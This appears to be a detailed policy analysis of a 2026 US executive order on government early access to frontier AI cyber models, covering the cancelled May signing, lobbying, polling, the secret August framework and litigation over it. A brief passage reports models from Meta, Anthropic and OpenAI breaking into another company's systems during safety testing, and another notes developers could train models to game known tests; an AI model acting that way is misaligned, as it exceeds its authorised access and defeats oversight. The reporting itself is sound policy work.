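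People who otherwise disagreed about the order criticized the secrecy of the threshold. Ball said that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the model they were training was covered. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) adds that the order did not provide for even an unclassified summary to Congress, and that smaller companies and outside researchers could not check whether the NSA applied its standard consistently.

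She also attributes the secrecy to the risk that adversaries could study published tests to work out which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train a model to do well or badly on tests they had seen. These are good reasons to hide the test questions, but weaker reasons to hide the passing mark. Ball's colleague Samuel Hammond proposed that the NSA keep its questions private and let anyone submit a model for a score. The draft partly met the objection by letting a developer ask about its own model and by allowing officials to share assessments "as appropriate". In August the White House had no plans to publish the finished framework either, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

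Officials shared in choosing the trusted partners, so they could favour some companies over others. A bank or security firm with early access could repair its systems before its competitors knew what to look for. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, noted that the order contained no criteria for choosing partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge the problem but think the cyber threat is serious enough to justify accepting it. Project Glasswing had the same drawback, except that a private company chose the partners.

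Many people wondered why the Treasury should run a clearinghouse for software flaws, since CISA and NIST normally handle such work. A technology industry source asked in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) what the Treasury's "substantive expertise in this area" was. Sara Ann Brackett, another of the Atlantic Council's commentators, worried about duplication. NIST already runs the National Vulnerability Database, the main public catalogue of software flaws, which had a historically large backlog. An inspector general had just criticised the database's funding and its overlap with other agencies. Brackett thought a third agency without extra resources would add to the confusion.

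There are two plausible explanations for the choice of the Treasury, neither of which involves expertise in software. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), attributes the choice to the importance of protecting banks and to Bessent's own activity since April. Ferren suggests that the Treasury may be one of the few places with enough capacity left after the administration's own cuts to the federal cybersecurity workforce, which would make the choice sensible in the short term. The NSA and CISA would still have given the clearinghouse technical advice.

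The same industry source told Axios that companies did not know whether they could still share a model with allied governments during the 90 days. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had already tested Mythos. The draft did not forbid such sharing, but a foreign institute that counted as one of the "other trusted partners" would have had to wait until the American government's turn was over, and American officials would have helped decide whether it got the model at all. Mowshowitz saw the same risk for METR, an independent American evaluator.

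Supporters of the order did not answer this directly. Will LaRivee, also writing for the Atlantic Council, hoped that the American process could lead to common tests and coordinated reporting of flaws among allies. Hammond expected the NSA's involvement to have the opposite effect, because European customers might not trust a model that an American spy agency had examined first.

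## Why the signing on May 21 was called off

By Tuesday, May 19, the White House thought the draft was settled enough to describe to the companies it would affect. Two days later, Trump refused to sign it. His explanation is on video, but most of what is known about how he decided comes from anonymous sources, who disagree about who persuaded him and when.

### From the briefing to the cancellation

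Industry officials received a summary of the order on Tuesday, according to the Politico report *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). At a press briefing the same day, Vice President Vance declined to discuss the details but said Trump wanted to be "pro-innovation" and that the administration also wanted to protect people, according to *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026).

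Officials also briefed David Sacks early that week, although he had left his White House post in March. The Washington Post's account, reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), names three of the people who briefed him: Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Will Scharf, the staff secretary at the White House. Sacks reportedly told them he could live with the order but pressed for a shorter window than 90 days.

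On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office for the following afternoon. Amodei was among those invited, according to The Daily Record's *Trump delays executive order on AI oversight hours before planned signing* (2026). Three months earlier, Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The invitations went out late partly because the date kept changing. Gold and Holmes report in CNN's *White House postpones executive order on AI* that the White House had already put off the signing several times.

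Officials were still arguing late on Wednesday night about how much the order would burden the industry. Sacks began raising objections that night and called Trump on Thursday morning. Around midday, at an Oval Office event about a rule on refrigerants, Trump told reporters that he had postponed the signing. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that it was canceled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. The White House emailed its guests an apology and promised details of "a future date".

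Politico made the draft order public the next day in *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order* (Cai, 2026). Readers could then compare the text with what Trump and Sacks had said about it.

### Trump's explanation

Trump said he postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He said the United States was leading China and everyone else, and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. According to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), he also said that AI was doing "tremendous good" and bringing in jobs, and added, "I really thought that could have been a blocker."

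Trump did not say which aspects of the order he disliked, and Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026), a Bloomberg story, notes that he specified no changes. On Friday morning he said in an interview that he had "many" specific concerns about the draft, according to Burns, Miller and Haslett's *Trump had ‘many’ concerns about AI draft policy order*.

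Trump's remarks leave little doubt that he objected to the order's content and did not call off the signing merely because of scheduling. They are less clear about what he thought the order would do. Most of the draft directed federal agencies to defend their own computers, which could hardly block an AI company. The part most likely to slow companies down was the period of government access before a model went to other partners, but Trump did not mention it on Thursday.

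### Who changed his mind

Sacks's call to Trump is the best-supported explanation. A senior White House official and two people familiar with the matter told Cai and colleagues that the plan fell through after Sacks raised objections directly with the president. The official said Sacks had called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". A senior administration official gave the Washington Post a similar account of Sacks's arguments. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) also reported that the cancellation followed his involvement.

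Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment. In public remarks before and after the cancellation, he made much the same argument that the anonymous officials attribute to him, which makes their account more credible. Still, the official who blamed Sacks spoke for a staff he had embarrassed, and blaming an outsider's phone call spared them from explaining why they had arranged a ceremony for an order the president was not ready to sign.

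Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that Trump had also heard from Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops AI models, and from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Both reportedly warned that the new system could hold back the technology.

Musk and Meta denied changing the president's mind. "I still don't know what was in that executive order," Musk wrote on X, adding that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Meta also said Zuckerberg's conversation with Trump came after the decision.

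The reports also disagree about when the conversations took place. Axios put those with Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. *Silicon override* opens by saying that the calls helped persuade Trump not to sign, but one of its sources places those with Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had announced the postponement. If that source is right, those two calls could not have influenced his decision.

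The afternoon calls may still have affected the outcome. The same source said Trump told his staff after them that the order could not move forward. He may have decided to delay after talking to Sacks, then become firmer after hearing from Musk and Zuckerberg. This would fit both the denials and the source's timeline, though it conflicts with Axios's. It would also mean the two executives mattered less than many headlines suggested.

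Semafor, also citing anonymous sources, adds that the industry succeeded because it could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, mentions reported efforts to get Vance's staff to take the industry's concerns to Trump, but neither account identifies an official who did so. The reported sympathy at the National Economic Council is a little surprising, because two weeks earlier its director, Hassett, had compared the planned order to drug approval. His staff may have disagreed with him.

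One source told Axios that the delay was mainly because Trump "just hates regulation", an explanation that doesn't depend on lobbying. The source was hardly neutral, and also called the order unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted" ("doomers" is a dismissive term for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe). But Trump's record supports the claim, since he had revoked Biden's AI order on the day he returned to office. His dislike of regulation probably explains why one call from Sacks was enough, but not why he balked on Thursday rather than on one of the many earlier days when his staff were negotiating the text.

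Another reason for the delay was that some chief executives could not come at such short notice, according to four people familiar with the planning who spoke to Cai and colleagues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were expected to send lower-ranking executives. Some of Nextgov's sources also said several chief executives could not attend.

Before Trump signed in June, the White House cut the 90-day window to 30 days, which suggests that the dispute over the text mattered more than poor attendance. Attendance might well have made him more willing to postpone, since he likes to appear with the heads of large companies. But if that had been the main problem, he could have signed the same text a few days later with a better guest list.

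Most likely, Sacks gave a president who already disliked regulation a reason to call off the signing, and the other calls and the absent executives made that easier. Frazier and Rozenshtein see a wider problem. Officials had negotiated for weeks with the industry's help but had no reliable process for settling the remaining disagreements, so policy depended on whom the president had spoken to last. They also warn that if a serious AI-enabled attack comes before the government has agreed on a procedure, the White House will have to improvise one under great pressure and will probably go too far.

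### Sacks's argument against the draft

Together, the anonymous accounts and Sacks's own remarks give a fairly complete argument against a formal review. AI companies were already cooperating with the government, so it did not need to review their models formally. Companies would feel obliged to wait for the government's approval before releasing anything, even though the order called the process voluntary, and a later administration could make it compulsory. American companies would also release models more slowly, and China would catch up.

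There was good evidence that companies were cooperating, since Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public without being ordered to and CAISI had testing agreements with five large developers. On his podcast earlier in May, Sacks said that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", Pigman reports. Sacks accepted that the concerns about Mythos were legitimate and that the country needed defences, but he thought "AI ideologues or doomers" were using the model to build a permanent bureaucracy in Washington.

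On the podcast, he criticized an approval system, but the draft did not create one. Informal cooperation also may not have been enough. Kahn points out that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the security agencies' advanced cyber skills. The draft would have brought in the NSA, which has both.

Informal cooperation was also uneven. According to Kahn, the White House scrutinised Anthropic's plan to add Mythos users more closely than OpenAI's expansion of access to GPT-5.5, a model of nearly equal ability. A written framework would at least have given both companies the same procedure.

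Sacks's claim about cooperation is also hard to reconcile with his claim about delay. If companies were already letting the government test their models, a voluntary order should have changed little for them. He could answer that 90 days of access was much more than they were used to giving. That is a fair objection, but the White House could meet it by shortening the window.

His fear that the review would turn into licensing is harder to dismiss. The draft's clause against licensing addressed legal requirements but not informal pressure to comply. The White House could have reduced that pressure by promising not to penalise companies that stayed out, but the draft contained no such promise.

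Sacks also said the order could hold up incremental updates to existing models. Officials who had worked on the draft replied that companies only had to share models up to 90 days in advance and that minor updates would not be delayed, according to *Silicon override*. The published text does not mention updates, so a small update to a covered model would presumably be covered too. The government could have accepted a much shorter period for updates, but the rules for this did not exist yet, and the agencies would have had to write them into the framework later.

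Sacks pointed to the stricter AI rules Biden had introduced as a reason to worry about what a later administration might do with the order. White House officials replied that the order would not bind future administrations. This only partly answers him, because a future president would then be free to replace the voluntary order with a stricter one. A better reply is that a future president could impose stricter rules whether or not Trump signed. Biden had issued his reporting requirement in 2023 without any such framework to build on.

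A later president would probably also need Congress to make the system compulsory, because of the limits on executive authority that Dean Ball discussed in an interview for Lawfare. Sacks's point still has some political force, because legislators would find it easier to require an existing test, with trained staff and an agreed threshold, than to design a new one.

Sacks's argument about China depends on the length of the delay and the size of the American lead. In June he told Fox Business that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts" (*Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). By his figures, a 90-day delay would equal a third to a half of the lead.

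But a delay in release need not delay research, because the company could keep using the finished model internally and training the next one while the government examined it. The company would lose revenue and learn less from customers, who often find uses and faults that the developer has missed. These are real drawbacks, but they would not give China three months of progress.

*Silicon override* reports that some officials saw China as a reason to sign, arguing that without a review, China could use new American models to attack the United States. Trump's explanation to reporters included only Sacks's side of this argument.

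Sacks's reaction to the order that Trump signed on June 2 suggests that he objected mainly to the length of the review, and was willing to accept the risk of licensing once the review was short enough. He praised the order because it "expressly forbids" a licensing regime, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), a post on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, but the May draft had already contained that clause. The new order differed in cutting the review window from 90 days to 30. Sacks called the cut "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases, CyberScoop reported.

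### The companies that wanted it signed

Sacks told Trump about the industry's concerns, but two of the companies most affected supported the order. Kahn reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support for voluntary vetting. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor the same about OpenAI.

The week before the planned signing, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company wanted some version of its testing by CAISI to become "sort of a required thing at a national level", which was more than the May draft offered. OpenAI was also seeking rules from state governments. People with knowledge of the matter told Semafor that the White House had approved of that effort, even though Trump's December order threatened states whose AI laws he disliked.

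The two companies had less to lose than some competitors. Both already shared models with CAISI and limited access to their most capable cyber models, so the framework would have required fairly small changes from them. A rule that applied to everyone might also have stopped less cautious competitors from releasing similar models first, although a voluntary order could not guarantee this.

Even companies that accepted the plan wanted changes. Besides a shorter window, industry officials wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews, one person told Cai and colleagues. The summary companies received on Tuesday, before the signing was called off, met that request by giving the NSA the final say on which models counted.

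The positions of Meta and xAI are less clear. Musk said he did not know what the order contained. xAI had agreed two weeks earlier to let CAISI test its models. Zuckerberg's views are known mainly from the unnamed sources who described his call.

### The split among Republicans

Trump was also under pressure from supporters who wanted much stricter rules. The letter signed by Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives came from Humans First, a group whose slogan is that technology should serve people and not replace them. The signers included the group's chairwoman, the activist Amy Kremer, and about three dozen church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. The group sent it to Trump on Friday, May 15, and Axios published parts of it the following Monday.

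The letter compared powerful AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and said "unelected elites" should not experiment on the public without safeguards. Gizmodo describes it as urging Trump to sign the order. In the passages Axios quotes, the signers support mandatory testing and government approval before a model is deployed, neither of which was in the draft order. Bannon and OpenAI both wanted the government to act, but they don't appear to have wanted the same action.

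The dispute put Trump between two groups he depends on. Musk, Sacks and the large AI companies are important donors who could help fund future Republican campaigns. But many Republican voters worried about losing jobs to AI and about rising electricity bills, as *Silicon override* notes.

A poll taken shortly before the draft circulated found strong Republican support for testing. Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters on May 8–10 for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It told them that Trump was considering a plan to "allow the federal government to test advanced AI systems for national security risks" before public release, and asked whether they supported it. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 47% strongly supported the plan, 30% somewhat supported it, and 13% opposed it. The margin of error was four points.

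In the poll, 71% of respondents preferred legally required independent security testing for advanced AI, 17% preferred voluntary testing by the companies and 12% preferred no testing standards. Respondents also supported, by 81%, giving the government the authority to delay a model that national security experts considered a serious cyber or biological threat.

Some of the questions encouraged these answers. The question about the testing plan presented it as Trump's, which probably made it more attractive to Republicans. Another asked respondents to choose between a remark by Sacks, "We've got to let the private sector cook," and one by Bessent, "We're going to make sure that things stay safe." Respondents preferred Bessent's by 71% to 12%, but few people would oppose staying safe. A third offered a choice between a review of AI models like the FDA's and mandatory government approval before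 release, so anyone who preferred a voluntary system could only answer "neither".

*The AI Safety Majority*, an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters of all parties, shows the effect of wording more clearly. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, the closest of the reported results to what the draft proposed. Even so, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least five to two in every version.

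These results make it unlikely that Trump cancelled the signing to please Republican voters. They do not show that voters wanted this particular order, because the ARI poll came before the text was public and had no questions about a 90-day period or voluntary access.

The administration remained divided. Bessent, Wiles, Cairncross and Kratsios had all worked on the policy. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a faction, reportedly including Bessent, that wanted Trump to sign. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) reports that two senior officials later told Politico the West Wing had split into three main camps, one of which favoured lighter regulation to help the industry compete with China.

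After the cancellation, Burns and colleagues reported that officials and industry representatives still expected some policy on models like Mythos. A federal official told the Washington Post that the order had not been abandoned and that the White House would probably return to it, though it was unclear in what form.

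## The order signed on June 2 and how it has been carried out

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on Tuesday, June 2, twelve days after he called off the ceremony for the May draft. The final order shortened the government's early access to models and otherwise changed very little from the draft. Agencies had until July 2 to do most of the defensive work, and until August 1 to set up the classified tests and the voluntary framework. In early August the White House announced that the framework was complete, but kept its terms secret.

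### What changed from the draft

The draft that Gizmodo printed and the signed text in the Federal Register differ in two substantive ways. The draft allowed up to 90 days of government access before the other trusted partners received the model, and the order allows up to 30. The draft also directed agencies to consult the director of NIST, while the order directs them to consult the Secretary of Commerce through that director. The other differences are copy edits, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government". The passages on the clearinghouse, the classified threshold, the choice of trusted partners and licensing are identical.

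The Commerce Secretary's addition was a limited change. Commerce already had a say under the draft through CAISI, its testing centre, which is part of NIST. The signed text adds Lutnick himself, who can take a disagreement to the president, and that may have mattered while officials were fighting over which agency should test models. But he has no formal part in the most important decision, which is what counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA still decides that, and the list of officials the director must consult includes nobody from Commerce.

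Anthropic gave Mythos to its Glasswing partners on April 7, so a full 30-day window would have opened on March 8, while a 90-day window would have opened on January 7. The later date is more realistic because Anthropic may not have had a finished model in January.

The politics would have been worse, though. On January 7 Anthropic and the Pentagon were still negotiating over their contract. By March 8 Hegseth had signed the supply-chain risk designation, and Anthropic sued the next day. To use the framework, Anthropic would have had to give its most capable model to the NSA, part of the department it was about to sue. The company might still have agreed, since it briefed senior officials before the launch.

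The cut from 90 days to a month probably still gives testers enough time to learn roughly what a model can do. But it leaves vendors much less time to fix the flaws that testers find, and everyone else much less time to install the patches.

Opinions differ on how much the cut helped the industry. Sacks called it "a game changer". Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who is now a managing director at the lobbying firm BGR (2026), called it "a minor win", because the government would still set the standard for covered models and help choose the partners. In his view, Sacks won the battle over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed".

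Cooksey is right about the text. Sacks had warned in May that a voluntary review could become compulsory, and the signed order adds no protection against that. But Sacks had also pressed for a shorter window, and two months matter to a company that releases several models a year.

### Signed without a ceremony

According to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), Trump signed the order without ceremony. The White House announced it in a social media post that described a process for companies to voluntarily share "cutting-edge cyber models". "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", the White House wrote, adding that such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

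The denial was accurate, because the order covers only models above the NSA's threshold. It did not rule out oversight of those models, the ones the companies and their critics had been arguing about.

The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was also milder than the order. It described the classified tests as a process "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that companies would evaluate their own models. But under the order the NSA's director makes the determination, and a company can hardly run a classified test without the government's help.

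Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. On the same day, Anthropic said it had given another 150 organisations access to Mythos, more than twice the number the White House had objected to in April. The order's procedure for jointly choosing partners did not exist yet, and it is unclear whether officials had agreed to the larger group.

On June 5 Trump followed the order with a national security memorandum on AI. Such a memorandum instructs federal agencies but can't by itself oblige a private developer to hand over a model, so early access still depended on the companies' consent.

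### How supporters and critics judged it

Much of the praise was for having a procedure at all. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told O'Brien that the order was imperfect but "a step in the right direction". Ferren had doubted that early access would give defenders enough time, but still thought the order was a good start that needed stronger policy to follow.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order too, but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He had a point, but the two policies differ. Biden's order required companies to report the results of their own safety tests, while Trump's would let government experts use the model themselves. That should teach them more, but it depends on the company agreeing.

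Londoño worried most that the threshold was vague. The order refers to "advanced cyber capabilities" and leaves the rest to classified tests and the NSA's director. Londoño called that much discretion a "dangerous precedent" and feared that the government could "weaponize" it against a company it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. The designation alone would do little damage, since a company whose model passes the threshold can still decline to share it. It would do more harm if customers took it as a warning, or if officials used it to justify another measure that the company could not refuse.

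The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that the criteria would also be set without the usual process for federal standards, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers public comments. It said the order could push American and foreign AI companies further apart, because foreign governments might object if their developers gave an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

Ropes & Gray also explained how a voluntary scheme can become a duty without any new law. If most leading developers take part, participation starts to look like what a careful company does. A developer that stayed out could then face informal pressure and damage to its reputation, and after an accident a court might ask why it had skipped a precaution that its competitors took. The firm compared this with California's certification scheme for AI companies that sell to the state, which applies only to those vendors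 but can shape what other customers expect.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, went further. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes him on the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and on his fear that officials would use such open-ended orders to influence more than security, including what models may write. Nothing in the order's text refers to model content, and in its statement on the day of the signing, the White House gave free speech as a reason for restraint.

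Others thought the order too weak to matter. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and CSIS took it as proof that the administration's "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were still in control. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* argued that most of the order's effect depends on what developers choose to do, because participation is voluntary and the results are classified. It also doubted that the government had enough staff for a 30-day review, because CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees.

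The two complaints can both be true because they apply to different companies. A developer that sells to the government, or fears angering it, may feel it has no choice about following the framework, while one that wants nothing from Washington can ignore it with little consequence. The framework could therefore be most burdensome for the companies that were already cooperating.

### The clearinghouse and CISA's directives

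The Treasury had until July 2 to form the clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software flaws. That summer the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate cyber defence with AI. The Next Web described Gold Eagle as the companion to the framework, with the programme finding vulnerabilities and the framework identifying the models that need a review.

This is close to the clearinghouse's job, and Gold Eagle may well be the clearinghouse, though this is unconfirmed. If so, it seems to have launched after July 2. The Treasury could still have formally met the deadline by forming the body first and opening it later.

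Companies had a legal reason to hesitate before joining the clearinghouse. Ropes & Gray warned that if someone sued a member over a breach, the plaintiff might be able to subpoena what the member had shared about its security flaws. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information offers some protection against lawsuits and antitrust claims, but only for sharing that meets its conditions. The legal risk could make the clearinghouse less useful, because the unfixed flaws that other members most need to hear about are also the riskiest for a company to disclose.

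CISA's instructions to civilian agencies were due on the same day. The White House announced the framework, but it is harder to confirm that CISA issued its instructions on time. CISA was short of staff for the work, with 2,200 people by the German Marshall Fund's count, down from 3,400 under the previous administration.

The order required the government's personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists by August 1, reportedly by 800 people. Even if CISA received all of them, it would be 400 short of its former size.

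### The summer talks and the August meeting

Officials spent much of the summer negotiating with the companies. On July 1 Reuters, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the two sides were in advanced talks on voluntary standards for releasing new models. Officials worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere might misuse American AI.

The standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use the models at home and abroad. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes the standards as an attempt to formalise the review sketched in the June order, following months of infighting in the administration.

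The talks went on until the deadline, though the newspaper's sources had thought an announcement might come within a week. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sent back edits to a draft of the framework in late July, according to a Politico story cited by Fortune (2026).

The deadline was Saturday, August 1. On Monday, August 3, a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that talks about the next steps were under way with "many more" companies than those three, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* noted that afternoon that the official gave no details of the framework's contents. The administration's statement is therefore the only evidence that the agencies met the deadline.

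On Tuesday the White House held staff-level meetings with companies to go through the document. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those taking part. Semafor reported that morning that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details. That appears to conflict with accounts that three of them had edited a draft about a week earlier. Perhaps those three had seen the draft but not the final version, and Meta had seen neither.

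### What the framework reportedly contains

Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings who spoke to Axios. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose weights the developer does not release) that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

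The reported definition is looser than the order, which called for a threshold based on measured ability in cyber operations. The agencies may have set a precise threshold and kept it in a separate classified document, as the order allows, or they may have failed to agree on one. A company with only the reported definition could not tell whether its next model was covered, and would have to ask.

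The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework excludes open ones and states that nothing in it should restrict them once they are released. The main argument for the exclusion is that Chinese developers publish many strong open models, and a review that slowed only American ones might lead users to choose Chinese models instead. Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent advocate of open models, sent staff to the August meetings. Huang had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing does not show that he asked for the exclusion or caused it.

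The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall a model once it is published, so a check has to come before release to make a difference, whereas the developer of a closed model can still limit who uses it after an alarming test result. A company could also avoid the review by publishing its model, though few would do so for that reason alone because they would lose the income from selling access.

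The sources also said that a model would stay in a high-security environment during the 30 days, that only some employees could use it, and that detailed logs would record who did. These precautions guard against theft of the weights. Ropes & Gray had advised developers to study the terms on intellectual property before agreeing to anything.

At the meeting, officials encouraged companies to share models that were as close to release as possible, which should make the results more reliable. But a developer that gets bad results a few weeks before a launch has little time to change the model and a strong commercial reason not to delay.

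Various officials would take part in the review instead of a single office. That may ease Londoño's fear that one official could use the process against a disfavoured company. It could also leave a developer with no one to give a clear answer before the month ends.

Nobody outside the process knew which trusted partners would get early access, or whether they could include foreign governments. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond.

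### The argument over secrecy

The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, which many people had expected to read. The White House official who spoke to Axios on August 3 said the administration had no duty to "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified.

This argument is weak when applied to a document that mostly sets out procedure. An adversary would learn much more from the test questions than from how a company applies for a review, how long the review takes or what happens to the model in the meantime.

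Smaller companies had the clearest reason to object. Semafor noted that a company that hadn't been briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to join a scheme it couldn't read. Nolan (2026) reported critics' warning that Washington "may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), by September a coalition from the left and the right was calling for the scheme to be published, and the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

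Some of this harm may be limited. Axios's sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, and open-source developers don't need to follow a review that excludes their models. The secrecy matters more to a company about to reach the threshold, and to a bank or security firm that wants to become a trusted partner but doesn't know how to apply.

The Cato Institute (2026), whose analyst had welcomed the order in June, was much more critical on August 10, objecting that the public would not learn the criteria, the participants, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any result. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) made a similar case for strengthening the order, arguing that people should not have to accept important AI systems on "institutional faith" without evidence they can check.

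Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the non-profit group filed a Freedom of Information Act request in August for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it, and sued on September 1. The Act lets anyone request federal records, with exceptions for classified material and some other kinds. The defendants in the group's *Complaint* (2026) include the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls.

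The group goes further than the evidence when it argues that the executive branch "is now choosing which companies can release their products" without any legal authority. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and no reported term of the framework lets officials forbid a release. A voluntary arrangement also needs less legal authority than a compulsory one. But if companies treat the government's agreement as necessary, it is reasonable to ask what law authorizes the arrangement, and nobody can answer that properly while the document is secret.

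The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything. The legible parts showed little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the White House still had not released the text. The two sides reached an agreement in the lawsuit that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined in a letter to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

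### Who tests the models, and which ones

CAISI had tested more models than any other civilian office, and its published findings gave outsiders some idea of what the government was learning. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause those reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the matter on June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The pause interrupted the main public record of federal testing just as the testing was becoming more important, though it might have been sensible while the agencies decided what to classify.

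By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That raised concerns about its independence, since a technical finding is less useful if people suspect that the president's staff influenced it. The suspicion would be strongest in a case involving Anthropic, which the administration was still fighting in court.

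The government was reviewing new models before the framework existed. On July 10, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the latest and most powerful models from OpenAI and Anthropic had received "nods from the government before wide release", something that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". Officials and companies praised each other for the collaboration, but Axios described it as a scramble that better planning could have avoided.

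These are the clearest known cases of review under the new policy, and they fit the prediction that a voluntary scheme would become less voluntary in practice. Within six weeks of the order's signing, two leading developers had waited for something like approval, even though the order gives nobody the power to approve a release. The order was probably not the only reason they waited. By then the government had also used compulsory export controls on models that Anthropic had already released.

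Semafor's sources expected the framework to mirror these existing evaluations, so it may mostly have formalized what officials were already doing. The government has not published a list of the models reviewed under the completed framework since August 1, and as of early December, no public results showed whether a review had led a developer to change a model, delay it or choose different partners.

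### The companies' commitment in September

At the end of September, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump described as "morally binding". Its internal controls and outside audits deal with a different problem from the June framework.

Under the framework, government experts examine a model shortly before it goes to partners, to find out how it could be used to attack computers. An auditor examines the company instead, usually checking whether it has rules, whether its staff follow them and whether anyone notices when they do not. An auditor of Anthropic in April might have looked into how an outsider could have gained unauthorised access to Mythos, which the company was then investigating. The NSA would have been more interested in the flaws that Mythos could find in Windows or in a bank's payment software.

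Only government access can give defenders a head start. A private auditor reports to a committee of the company's board and has no role in warning software vendors. The auditor also lacks the classified knowledge that would help it judge how an enemy might use the model.

Internal controls can prevent accidents that happen long before a government review. Nolan reported in early August that Meta had become the third large developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. Reviewers who receive a nearly finished model a month before release would be too late to prevent such a break-in. Isolating the test computers better might have prevented it, and an auditor can check whether a company does this.

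The June order lets the developer decide what to do about bad test results. An auditor could also help with this weakness, because the company might then have to explain to its board why it ignored an NSA warning. That would depend on whether the auditor could see the warning, which may be classified, and whether the auditor was independent. Companies normally pay their own auditors, and financial auditing has long had trouble with audit firms reluctant to upset a client.

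## Export controls on Anthropic's later models and proposals for binding powers

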